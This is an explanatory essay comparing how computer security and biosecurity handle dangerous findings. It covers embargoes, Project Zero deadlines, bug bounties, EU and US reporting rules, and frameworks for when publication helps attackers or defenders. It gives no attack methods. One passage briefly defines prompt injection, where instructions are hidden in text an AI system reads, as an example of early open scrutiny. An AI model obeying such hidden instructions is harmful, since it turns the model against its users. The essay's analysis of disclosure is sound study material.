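# Disclosure and precaution norms in biosecurity and computer security

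## The two communities and how they treat a dangerous finding

Disclosure norms are shared expectations, some written and some only customary, about whom to tell after discovering a way to cause harm, how soon and in how much detail. Precaution norms cover whether to look for such dangers in the first place. Computer security and biosecurity have each developed both, but their norms differ widely. People who find flaws in software usually tell the maker, wait a fixed time and publish. Many people who work on the threat of engineered pandemics discourage the search for new weaknesses and keep quiet about those they already know.

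The difference is surprising at first, because the two fields start from the same difficulty. In *What Biosecurity and Cybersecurity Research Have in Common*, Hoyt (2017) pointed out that a scientist has to isolate and grow a pathogen before developing a vaccine against it, and that a security researcher has to learn how to break into a computer system to defend it. Hoyt warned that either kind of knowledge can also be used to make a weapon.

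### A browser flaw and a virus

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in Google's Chrome browser that would let a malicious web page take over a visitor's computer. The flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness in a system that an attacker could use. A program that uses it is an exploit, and a change to the browser that removes it is a patch. The flaw is a zero-day until the people who can fix it know about it.

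The researcher next fills in a form on Google's bug tracker, where the company takes reports of security bugs. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* explains that the company considers every valid report for a cash reward once a fix exists. The conditions for payment are a fair guide to what Google wants from a finder. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, only the first usable report of a flaw earns money, which makes sense only because of rediscovery, when a second person independently finds the same vulnerability. A researcher who publishes the bug, or shares it for a purpose other than fixing it, will typically lose the reward, and Google pays nothing for reports that come through a broker. Google calls disclosure "a two-way street" and in return accepts a duty to fix serious bugs within a reasonable time.

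This arrangement is called coordinated disclosure, or, in older usage, responsible disclosure. The finder first tells those who can fix the vulnerability, then publishes after an agreed or fixed time. The period of silence, called the embargo, is often 90 days. The alternative, full disclosure, means publishing everything immediately, whether or not a patch exists. Researchers can ignore Google's conditions if they are willing to forgo the money, but those who follow them can expect a patched browser and a public write-up.

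Suppose a virologist with a US federal grant sees, partway through a project, that a change to a virus might make it spread more easily. Since July 2026, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) has covered this situation. It lists seven outcomes, the fourth of which includes greater transmissibility. Others include making an agent more harmful, weakening vaccine protection, and bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent. Research with a biological agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could have serious consequences for society and it seeks, achieves, or runs a substantial risk of one of the seven outcomes. Federal agencies may not fund such research.

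If the project may meet that definition, the virologist must halt it immediately and, within 24 hours, notify the funding agency and the institution's review committee and designated official. Failure to recognise and report such a result can lead to loss of the grant and of eligibility for federal life-science money for up to five years. If the virologist suspects only that the work could potentially lead to one of the outcomes, the project must also stop, but the 24-hour limit does not apply. The virologist and the committee write a first analysis of risks and benefits and inform the agency. The pause may be long. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, kept projects already labelled "potential" on pause until the agency had set its own requirements.

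Both researchers must therefore report quickly. The bug report goes to engineers who can remove the flaw, while the virologist's notice goes to people who can stop an experiment but cannot change what the virus could become. Google offers a payment for reporting, and the government threatens a penalty for not reporting. The two cases differ most over publication, since only the browser researcher has a date for it. The United States Government asks authors to describe their precautions to journals on request, suggests that editors consider stricter review, and tells institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or safety. It does not forbid publication as such, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the official summary, disclaims any intention to impede publication of basic or applied research.

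The policy covers research with biological agents and does not prohibit purely computational work unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. A virologist who thinks of a dangerous experiment but never proposes it seems to fall outside the policy. What to do with such an idea is left to custom, and biologists disagree about it.

Biosafety means preventing the accidental release of harmful organisms, and biosecurity means preventing their theft or deliberate misuse. Dual-use research produces results that could be used for both benefit and serious harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) applies "gain of function" to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, including the many that arise in nature. The dispute is over gain-of-function research that makes pathogens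 more dangerous. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The virologist's result could be one even if the motive for publishing it is good.

### Kaufman's comparison

Jeff Kaufman moved from software engineering to biosecurity and, about a year later, wrote *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023) to explain how the two fields' cultures differ to people making the same move. The paper identifies three habits that he considers good in computer security and bad in biosecurity.

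- **Openness.** Researchers write up in depth how they found a vulnerability, so that others learn to find similar ones. They may hold the details back for a few months while the maker works on a patch, and then they go public.
- **Breaking things to fix them.** Faced with a new system, a researcher tries to compromise it, and if that works by hand, builds a demonstration that does it in milliseconds. Researchers also publish automated search tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program masses of odd input until something fails. (Red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses, is the formal version of this habit.)
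- **Curiosity.** A hint of a weakness is a reason to dig, and "you don't need to know that" is a remark to ignore.

Kaufman thinks these habits have greatly benefited computer security. He expects someone who brings them into biosecurity to find the field strange and "potentially rotten", because people there talk about information hazards and stay silent about what they have discovered.

His explanation is based on what people can do once they know of a vulnerability. In computing, some company can fix the product, and disclosure has helped to build the expectation that it will do so promptly. Users have various fairly cheap ways to protect themselves in the meantime, and programmers can change how they write software to avoid repeating the mistake. In biology, there is no vendor to provide a fix, and developing one for a single threat can take years. A general fix may not exist, and protecting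 people without one could be enormously expensive.

These reasons apply more to particular weaknesses than to whole fields, which makes the argument narrower than its title but also stronger. Nobody can patch a weakness in the human lung, but companies that make DNA to order can close gaps in their synthesis screening, the checks they run on orders and customers for signs of danger. Kaufman's own test seems to favour telling the companies about such gaps. Conversely, a flaw in a device that no one maintains looks more like a biological problem, because no vendor is left to fix it.

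To show how the silence feels from inside, Kaufman asks readers to imagine a computerised world that never developed security. Self-spreading programs such as the Morris worm, Blaster and Samy never happened. A few people discovered SQL injection, a way of slipping commands to a database through an ordinary input field, but kept it to themselves. Society automated everything anyway, with driverless cars and robot surgeons about as secure as the original Sendmail, an early mail program. The programmers who wrote all this code have moved on, and nobody remembers how it works. Anyone who seriously tried could cause immense destruction, but this hasn't happened because the people with the skill have better things to do. Kaufman writes that bringing today's publication habits into that world "would not go well".

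He thinks the level of caution he sees in biosecurity is about right, but he isn't happy about it. If people could discuss what worries them most, work would go faster and prioritizing problems would be easier.

### What his readers objected to

The thought experiment drew the most criticism. One commenter called the imagined world unstable because people would break into systems as soon as they noticed they could gain something from it, or even just get a laugh, and would learn from one another. Kaufman agreed that history could not have gone that way, but he meant the example to show that a norm people admire might fit a different situation badly. The concession somewhat weakens his argument, because the comparison works only if biology has seen few attacks so far for lack of motivated attackers, and he assumes this in the thought experiment without arguing for it. Another commenter offered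 partial support for the assumption, arguing that computer defences protect enormous sums of money, so people would have a strong financial reason to break a norm of silence there, while biology has no obvious equivalent.

The same critic also argued that if the structure is that fragile, leaving it alone only lets it grow taller before it falls. Kaufman replied that importing computer security's norms unchanged would very likely kill everyone, and that there are ways to improve defences without advertising weaknesses. He added that computer security works best when scrutiny starts early. His example was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Researchers were openly trying out and discussing such attacks in 2023, before most people depended on AI agents, whereas nobody had the chance to inspect biological life before depending on it.

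Understanding how something works is most of what it takes to break it. Kaufman's response was to judge biology area by area rather than shut it all down. He put research into predicting which pathogens could cause a pandemic at one end of the range and pest-resistant crops at the other.

Another reader doubted his premise about computers. Computer security is poor worldwide, and it isn't obvious that it would be worse if the discoverers of SQL injection had told only governments, operators of critical infrastructure and fellow researchers. Others thought he had left out the most obvious difference, that most computer disasters cost money and a biological one could kill a great many people. Stakes that high strengthen the case for caution, but his reasons are still needed, because if a vaccine could reach everyone within a week of a warning, the size of the threat would be an argument for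 warning people.

The hardest objection to answer was about institutions. One commenter argued that most biosecurity professionals are close to the universities that do the risky research, so they resemble a large company's security department more than independent hackers, and that anyone who behaved like a hacker would lose the standing to achieve anything. Kaufman's three reasons justify withholding a method but not reluctance to criticise a laboratory, and the two kinds of silence look alike from outside. In one example from the thread, someone doubted that any infection could kill everybody, and another participant answered that this was false "but probably can't get into why". That may have been the responsible reply, but it gave the doubter nothing to check.

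Some of the discussion moved towards a middle course. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Kaufman also posted the piece, the commenter slg raised the case of a newly found virus that would probably start a pandemic if released. Most people would want its genetic sequence in the databases that synthesis companies screen against, and some want those databases to be public, but then anyone could learn which sequences to seek. Kaufman pointed to SecureDNA, a system that uses cryptography to check orders without revealing the list of hazards to the companies or readable orders to the checker. Another commenter noted that a database could be open only to synthesis companies. This would be a form of managed access, in which only users who have passed a check receive sensitive data, methods or tools.

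### Three cultures, none of them uniform

Kaufman ends his post by distinguishing two sets of norms in biology. The caution he describes is common among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good, and among others who see the world similarly. The other set is older and much more widespread, and developed when the main threats were natural. Natural diseases can't exploit published research, so biologists lost nothing by publishing what they learned. Kaufman considers this older culture even more open than computer security's, and a very poor fit for a time when people might misuse the knowledge.

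Computer security includes independent researchers, academics, software makers' security teams and firms paid to break into their clients' systems. The field has never been completely open. Kaufman himself says that it was not always open and still isn't everywhere, and that researchers defend their ideals fiercely because some vendors try to hide flaws or silence the people who find them. The field also includes the brokers whom Google refuses to pay. Not all its members defer to biologists about biology. After the dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu, Schneier's *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research* drew on cryptography to argue that deleting technical details would not work.

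The cautious part of biosecurity is smaller, and includes people at charities and research groups as well as working scientists such as Kevin Esvelt of MIT, for whom Kaufman worked. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* reproduces an appeal in which Esvelt asks colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence" that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. Specialists disagree about the danger. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, whose account was more reassuring than the headlines. They said that biological weapons are hard to make and that nobody can aim or time them. Some members of the cautious community complain about its effects on their thinking, since junior members end up deferring to seniors whose reasons they never hear.

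Academic biology is the largest of the three: university virologists and microbiologists, their journals and their learned societies. Its members share information openly, but that doesn't mean they are careless with organisms. In *What can cybersecurity learn from biosecurity?*, Corn, a cybersecurity practitioner who sat on a campus biosafety committee, writes that he was startled by how seriously laboratory researchers took their protocols, and that he never sees this in his own field. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the cautious people are not all in one camp.

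Academic biologists differed widely in their reactions to the July 2026 policy. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supported robust oversight in principle but objected to the breadth of the definitions, which it expects to hinder preparation for outbreaks. Wain-Hobson, who has written weekly essays on risky virology since 2024, welcomed the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and called its treatment of borderline cases excellent. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund.

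## How software flaws are reported, fixed and published

The embargo in the browser example came out of a long dispute between the people who find flaws and the companies that sell software. In the early years of computer networks, finders reported flaws privately to the maker or, from 1988, to CERT, a US clearing house now known as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT checked each report, alerted the makers and published only once a fix was available. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, argues that waiting for a fix let makers keep flaws secret indefinitely by doing nothing, and that many flaws stayed open for years as a result. Some makers threatened researchers who wanted to publish, and people who announced a flaw without giving any details faced smear campaigns.

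### Publication as pressure

Frustrated researchers began to publish everything, mainly on Bugtraq, a mailing list opened in 1993 where anyone could discuss vulnerabilities in detail. Its members soon argued about whether publicity made companies fix flaws faster. A group called 8lgm had told the Unix company SCO about several bugs. *Full Disclosure works, here's proof* (Klaus, 1994) describes a post in which someone from SCO said the company had had time to fix them but started work on patches only when 8lgm said it would publish. Another participant bet that a private report would have produced the patches just as fast. Klaus conceded that he was offering opinions, not hard facts, and half-jokingly asked CERT for a graph of how long companies took to fix bugs with and without publicity.

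Vixie (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, thought CERT did a good service whenever it told software makers about a bug before everybody else knew. But he also wrote that attackers were usually already using the hole before anyone told CERT, and that some makers ignored the warning.

Full disclosure was also milder in practice than its name suggests. Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that maintained Bugtraq, wrote in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* that the list always encouraged people to notify the maker before posting details, and that many did. Posts contained home-made patches and workarounds more often than exploits. He admitted that publication put dangerous code into irresponsible hands, but argued that attackers often had exploits months or years before the maker heard of the problem, so silence protected users less than it seemed to.

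In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a new disclosure policy on the Bugtraq mailing list. It would now publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases (Hernan 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits.

A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the publishing of vulnerabilities as "information anarchy". He pointed to Code Red, Nimda and three other malicious programs that had appeared after researchers showed how the flaws behind them worked. Schneier answered with an idea he called the window of exposure, which can be drawn as a graph of the danger to users over time. The danger rises when somebody discovers the flaw and again as word spreads, then rises sharply when someone writes a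 tool that an unskilled person can run. It falls after the maker releases a patch, but never to zero, because many people don't install it. The total harm is the area under the curve. Secrecy is meant to keep the danger low, while publication is meant to shorten the period of danger by forcing the maker to fix the flaw sooner.

Schneier agreed with Culp that finders should give the maker a few weeks' notice and that handing out easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible. This position is close to coordinated disclosure, the compromise the industry reached. In his later essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, he called the compromise a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". He argued that makers treat a flaw largely as a public relations problem because most of the damage falls on their customers.

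### One flaw from report to write-up

Project Zero is a Google team that searches for vulnerabilities in widely used products, including those of other companies. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public tracker, has the dates for a flaw in Apple's system libraries:

| Date in 2026 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Project Zero reports the flaw to Apple, and the 90-day clock starts |
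| About 6 March | 7 | Project Zero announces that a report exists, without technical details |
| 11 May | 73 | Apple has a fix, and the first known user device receives it |
| 28 May | 90 | Project Zero would have published on this day if there had been no fix |
| 10 June | 103 | The 30 days for installing the fix end, and the technical report can go public |

The dates of the report and the fix are Project Zero's records, and the rest follow from its policy.

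Between those dates, the maker has to confirm that the flaw is real and work out how serious it is. If the maker replies that the report is invalid or that it won't issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the report along with its own assessment of the reply. Google Project Zero (2019) says this practice has led makers to assess its reports much more carefully. If the maker accepts the report, its engineers write and test a patch, often with the finder's help, since a first attempt can be incomplete or add a new vulnerability.

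The flaw also needs an identifier in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability one identifier for makers, administrators and scanning tools to use. Many large makers are authorized to assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC assigns the identifier in cases it coordinates if no affected maker has that authority or if the maker declines. The maker then issues an advisory, a notice that tells users which versions are affected and where to get the fix. The catalogue publishes the CVE record and supplies it to the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds its own entry.

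The technical write-up is published last. Attackers study patches to learn which flaws they fix, and Project Zero finds that attackers soon work out the details even when the maker and the finder say nothing. Defenders rarely have time for this analysis, so a write-up mostly helps defenders. It also shows other researchers where to look for similar bugs, a habit Kaufman admired in computer security and feared in biology.

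### Forty-five days or ninety

Finders have never agreed on one disclosure deadline. Google (2015) noted that Yahoo allowed 90 days and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, allowed 120. CERT/CC and Project Zero also set different deadlines, and they differ even more in how far they let circumstances change them.

| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
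| After a timely fix | Timing open to negotiation | 30 more days before details appear |
| If a patch is nearly ready | Timing open to negotiation | Up to 14 days' grace |
| If attackers already use the flaw | Likely to publish sooner | 7 days |
| Who hears early | The makers, and trusted parties who can help | The maker, and by default nobody else |

CERT/CC thinks that a 45-day deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter one wouldn't help. It allows more time when the repair means changing a standard or the core of an operating system, and it may decline to publish at all. Google's Project Zero allows very few exceptions. At its last count, it had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. Its policy gives only three days' grace, even for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A strict rule helps the finder because a maker gains nothing by asking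 for more time.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, who received the report, which product has the flaw and when the deadline expires. Companies often build other companies' software into their products, which can delay fixes. When a chip maker finishes a patch for its driver, for example, phone owners are no safer until the phone maker has picked it up, tested it and sent it out. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls the wait before the phone maker picks up the patch the upstream patch gap, and hopes that early public notice will prompt phone makers to ask the chip maker for the fix.

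He conceded that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to companies with no such customers, but argued that these are now a minority of the makers Project Zero deals with. He did not expect the notices to help attackers, since it is hardly surprising that a complicated program contains a bug. Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. Project Zero was still adding reports to the tracker in November 2026.

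### When many companies share the secret

An embargo is easiest to keep when one maker can fix the problem alone. Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in the design of computer processors, affected processors from several companies, and fixing them also required changes to operating systems and other software. Many competing firms therefore had to prepare in secret for the same day. Project Zero, which had found some of the flaws, let the embargo run to 216 days, well over twice its normal limit and the longest of its ten exceptions.

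Four of the other nine exceptions were for flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems that let an attacker run code on the modem over the internet. Project Zero waited between 136 and 174 days to publish them. So even the team with the firmest deadline in the field has occasionally made exceptions for flaws that were unusually dangerous or hard to repair.

Each company added to an embargo is another that could leak the secret, and the slowest can delay everyone's patch. Someone must also decide whom to include, and although large customers want early notice, small ones are just as exposed. By default, Project Zero refuses requests to share its reports with affected organisations, because it has seen leaks become more likely, patches slow down and membership criteria vary. CERT/CC, by contrast, will warn critical infrastructure operators if it believes they are at risk. Both positions are defensible,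 and which is better probably depends on whether the people who hear early can do anything before a patch exists.

### Rewards and legal threats

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw, such as the reward for Chrome flaws. It can bring in reports from people who might otherwise sell what they found or keep it to themselves. It can also weaken the pressure that made coordinated disclosure work. Security Boulevard's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) reproduces a summary of Kendra Albert's talk on the contracts behind some programmes. Many companies run their bounties through outside platforms, and some require a finder to accept confidentiality terms before submitting a report. Those terms can permanently forbid publication, even if the company never fixes the flaw.

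When a finder agrees in writing not to publish a flaw without the company's permission, the company regains the control over publication that software makers had before 1993. Albert argues that courts wouldn't enforce all of these agreements and wants platforms to ban them. Only some programmes require such agreements. Under Google's terms for Chrome, a finder who publishes early loses only the reward.

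Researchers who find flaws have also had reason to fear legal action. In 2001 Niels Ferguson found a flaw in an Intel system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the break as theoretical, and customers had no way to judge who was right. Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, criticized a Boston court for interfering with disclosure and contrasted it with a Dutch court, which held that the chip company NXP had suffered damage from making and selling a faulty chip, not from the article that described it.

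Bambauer and Day proposed in *The Hacker's Aegis* that researchers who follow responsible disclosure rules should be immune from civil intellectual property claims. France adopted a narrower protection in 2016. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, the French safe harbour covers people who act in good faith and report only to the national cybersecurity agency. It does not protect someone who wants to publish a flaw because the software's maker has ignored their report.

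### Do deadlines make makers faster?

The economics behind the threat is simple enough to write down. Nizovtsev and Thursby, in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, imagine a maker for which a fix has a fixed cost F and each successful attack does an amount L of damage to its reputation. It releases a fix only if

F < Σ δⁱ · L · E(nᵢ)

where E(nᵢ) is the number of attacks it expects in period i, and δ, a number below 1, makes later losses count for less than early ones. While few attackers know of the flaw, the right-hand side may stay below F for ever, and it then pays the maker to do nothing. Publication pushes the number of attacks up and with it the maker's expected loss. The model can't prove that this happens in practice, since Nizovtsev and Thursby simply assume that a mass attack forces an immediate patch.

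Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues studied the effects of disclosure in work from 2003 and 2004. Using attack statistics, Arora's group found that immediate full disclosure led software makers to patch faster but also increased the number of attacks. Telang and Sunil Wattal found that announcing a vulnerability slightly lowered the maker's market value. A third paper, which was theoretical, concluded that makers always patch later than is best for society, and that neither instant publication nor permanent silence is the best policy. Together, these results favour delaying publication for a limited time, but they don't establish whether the limit should be 45 or 90 days.

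For more than ten years before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, when Project Zero set a deadline with a grace period, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the next 14 days. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

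About one flaw in eight was fixed only during the 14-day grace period, which suggests that makers work to the deadline. The comparison with earlier years is weaker evidence, since there was no control group and companies had other reasons to improve their update systems over the same period. Project Zero is also unusual among those who report flaws. It acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

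The tracker gives a rough idea of how quickly flaws are now fixed. By 3 November 2026 it listed 57 fixed flaws from that year's reports, about half of them fixed within 42 days and only three after more than 90. Six more were overdue, five of them in Google's own products, Android and Pixel phones.

### Reports that the law requires

Until recently, manufacturers handled vulnerability reports mostly according to custom and public pressure. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, has made part of this process a legal duty. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber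 Resilience Act* page. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month.

The manufacturer files once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The notice goes to the national incident response team of the country where the manufacturer has its main base, and normally to ENISA at the same time, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The national team passes it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold. In exceptional cases that team may delay sharing, which matters because a collection of reports on unpatched flaws would be valuable to a thief. Fines for missing the deadlines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

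The duty does not cover a zero-day that nobody has yet exploited, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. The reporting period starts when a first assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that an attack has occurred, even without a full investigation. Reporting a flaw to the authorities does not amount to publishing it. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but according to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* it may leave out technical details that would help further attacks. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists medical devices and most standalone cloud services among the exclusions. The rest of the Act, including a requirement that manufacturers have a coordinated disclosure policy, applies from December 2027.

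China's rules go further. Since September 2021, they have required makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, even if no one has used it in an attack. People who find flaws there normally may not publish them before a fix is available. The Chinese state therefore learns of flaws that have not yet been fixed anywhere, and could use that knowledge for spying as well as defence.

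### Where the process fails

This process works only if someone can write a patch and users install it. If a maker doesn't answer, CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* suggests asking CERT/CC to help reach it, and notes that some finders publish after giving notice. These steps work on a company that is slow or stubborn. If the company has closed, the threat of publication has no effect, and after 45 days the public may learn of a flaw with no better remedy than unplugging the device.

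Old products cause similar trouble while the maker is still in business. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn’t stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, who runs a compliance company, worries about firmware that a customer installed in 2021 and never changed. Makers can list what they sell today, but often don't know who still runs older versions or whether they could send those customers a fix. As a test, he suggests picking a product discontinued in 2020 and asking whether the maker or the customer would hear of an attack on it first.

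Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer's duty to report continues after support for a product ends, but its duty to deal with the product's vulnerabilities does not, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. A manufacturer may therefore have to tell the authorities within a day that criminals are breaking into an old router, but have no obligation under the Act to repair it.

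Some patches never reach the devices that need them. In 2001 Schneier didn't blame administrators for falling behind, because there were too many patches and many were sloppy and badly tested. Klaus had hoped that publicity would help here too, since administrators can more easily get money for a problem that everyone has heard of. Products that update themselves have since relieved users of much of this work, but not on every device. Project Zero's tracker records when the first known user device was protected for only 11 of the 57 fixed flaws, and in all 11 cases it was the day of the fix. These flaws were in products such as Windows and Oracle's VirtualBox, whose makers send patches straight to users. For most of the others, including flaws in phones' image software and the Linux kernel, the entry is "unknown".

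Schneier had already set one limit in the 2001 essay that defended full disclosure against Microsoft. He thought it was wrong to publish a vulnerability in a critical system, such as air traffic control, if the flaw was hard to fix and exploiting it would cause serious harm.

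## When publishing a weakness helps defenders more than attackers

Schneier's exception for air traffic control seems to conflict with a slogan that most security researchers learn early, "no security through obscurity". The slogan comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. His second rule was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of it. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the rule as "the enemy knows the system".

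Kerckhoffs's principle is mostly about how hard a secret is to replace. An army that loses a key picks a new one, but an army whose safety depends on a secret design has to re-equip every unit when the design leaks. Designers who follow the principle rely only on secrets they can easily replace. Many programmers have since stretched it into the broader claim that revealing how a system works makes it safer because outsiders find and report its flaws.

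Soldiers learn to keep their defenses secret. "Loose lips sink ships" was a slogan of the Second World War, and commanders don't publish maps of the minefields in front of their bases. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, tried to explain how secrecy could be right for soldiers and disclosure right for computer security experts.

### When secrecy stops working

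In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of his argument, Swire (2001) imagined a pit covered with leaves on a path near his house. The first trespasser may well fall in. But if he jumps clear, or survives the fall and warns his friends, the pit is useless against all of them, and they may post its location on the internet. How long a secret offers protection therefore depends on how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, and how easily they share what they learn. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) used these three variables to explain why computer security often differs from physical security.

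Secrecy protects computer systems poorly because attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and share what they learn. Probing a firewall costs almost nothing, and a hacker can do it thousands of times from anywhere in the world. Someone attacking a mass-market program can buy many copies, so losing a few to traps matters little. Swire compared hackers with video game players, who post cheats and walkthroughs almost as soon as a game comes out. He also noted that a maker can hardly tell millions of customers how to patch a flaw without attackers hearing about it too.

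Defenders can sometimes regain surprise, for instance by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks. Hidden cameras stay useful even against repeated attacks, because a burglar can walk past one without learning anything from it.

By 2004 Swire had a model based on how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of his article, names the four combinations.

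| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source (the code of a widely used encryption program) | Information sharing (a lead that one security agency has and another needs) |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain (a street map) | Military (the position of booby traps) |

A software flaw's position in this table can change over time. When a researcher first finds the flaw, publishing the details would help both attackers and defenders a lot, so under coordinated disclosure the researcher tells only the maker. Once a patch exists and attackers have begun to reverse-engineer it, the write-up helps them much less, so the flaw belongs in the open-source corner and the researcher can publish.

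Swire thought that open-source advocates too readily assumed that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to other people. In practice, one or more of these assumptions often fails. Whether the third holds depends on how the defenders are organised. An army knows who its friends are and can order them to fix something, but a software maker with millions of unknown customers can't, so a public announcement may be the only way to reach them.

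Swire also warned that companies with monopoly power and government agencies that face no competition tend to hide more than is good for society. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a follow-up article in which he separates the effect of disclosure on security from the owner's wish to beat its rivals. An owner may well present a commercial reason for silence as a security reason.

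Swire posted the article to the Full Disclosure mailing list, where hackers sharply criticized it. Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, rejected any comparison with physical security. He said Swire would know if someone had stolen his chair, and asked whether he would know if someone had hacked him that day. Swire replied that some physical situations also have many attacks and fast learning, and asked where the error was. Aitel's question still exposes a gap, because Swire's three variables describe what attackers learn but not whether defenders can see an attack and learn from it.

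Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* praised Swire's article but doubted that anyone could estimate how much attackers learn. Defenders who guess too low will wrongly believe that an attack is weeks away. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard to make.

Pathogens fit these variables awkwardly. Like mass-market software, human bodies exist in billions of nearly identical copies, which ought to make their weaknesses hard to hide. But an attacker can't test ideas on them thousands of times a day at no cost. CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity* summarizes Swire as arguing that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless. By that standard, a biological secret should last longer than a software one, though it wouldn't last as long if laboratory work became much cheaper.

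### Who can use what is published

Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that AI researchers arguing over GPT-2, a text-generating model, had borrowed their conclusions from computer security. They then divided the broad idea of "helping attackers" into parts in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020).

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. If they would, publication adds little. Researchers often make a related argument, that some other group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept this as a reason to publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, since a field in which everyone expects to be scooped will publish everything. That is sound advice for people writing a norm, but it is less convincing for one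 researcher who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week and that withholding their own would delay disclosure by only a few days.

To use a published weakness, attackers have to find the publication, understand it, and get enough information from it for their purpose. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others supply one step in a project that still takes years and a lot of money. Defensive research can also help attackers, since a description of a detection system may show how to evade it.

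From these two factors Shevlane and Dafoe derive what they call the Goldilocks zone. The least capable attackers can't apply the knowledge, and the most capable would have discovered it without help. Publication matters most to those in between. The zone is wider for some kinds of knowledge:

- **The "Einstein case".** Only a handful of scientists in the world could make the discovery, so even very capable attackers gain from reading about it.
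- **The "script kiddie" case.** Ready-made exploit code lets someone with hardly any skill attack a system, so the zone reaches down to the least capable.

A single publication can contain several kinds of knowledge, such as a new insight, which is most useful to experts who nearly had it themselves, and code, which most helps people who couldn't have written it. This is a good argument for CERT/CC's old practice of publishing flaws without exploits, though that practice protects less well against someone who can write the exploit from the description.

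How much publication helps defenders also depends on what they already know. A warning helps a lot when a system has many hidden weaknesses, and little when there is one obvious way to misuse it. It helps more if many people will start working on a solution once they hear it, but a solution also has to exist. Some weaknesses can be fixed with a small change, while others are part of the basic design, and some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defence.

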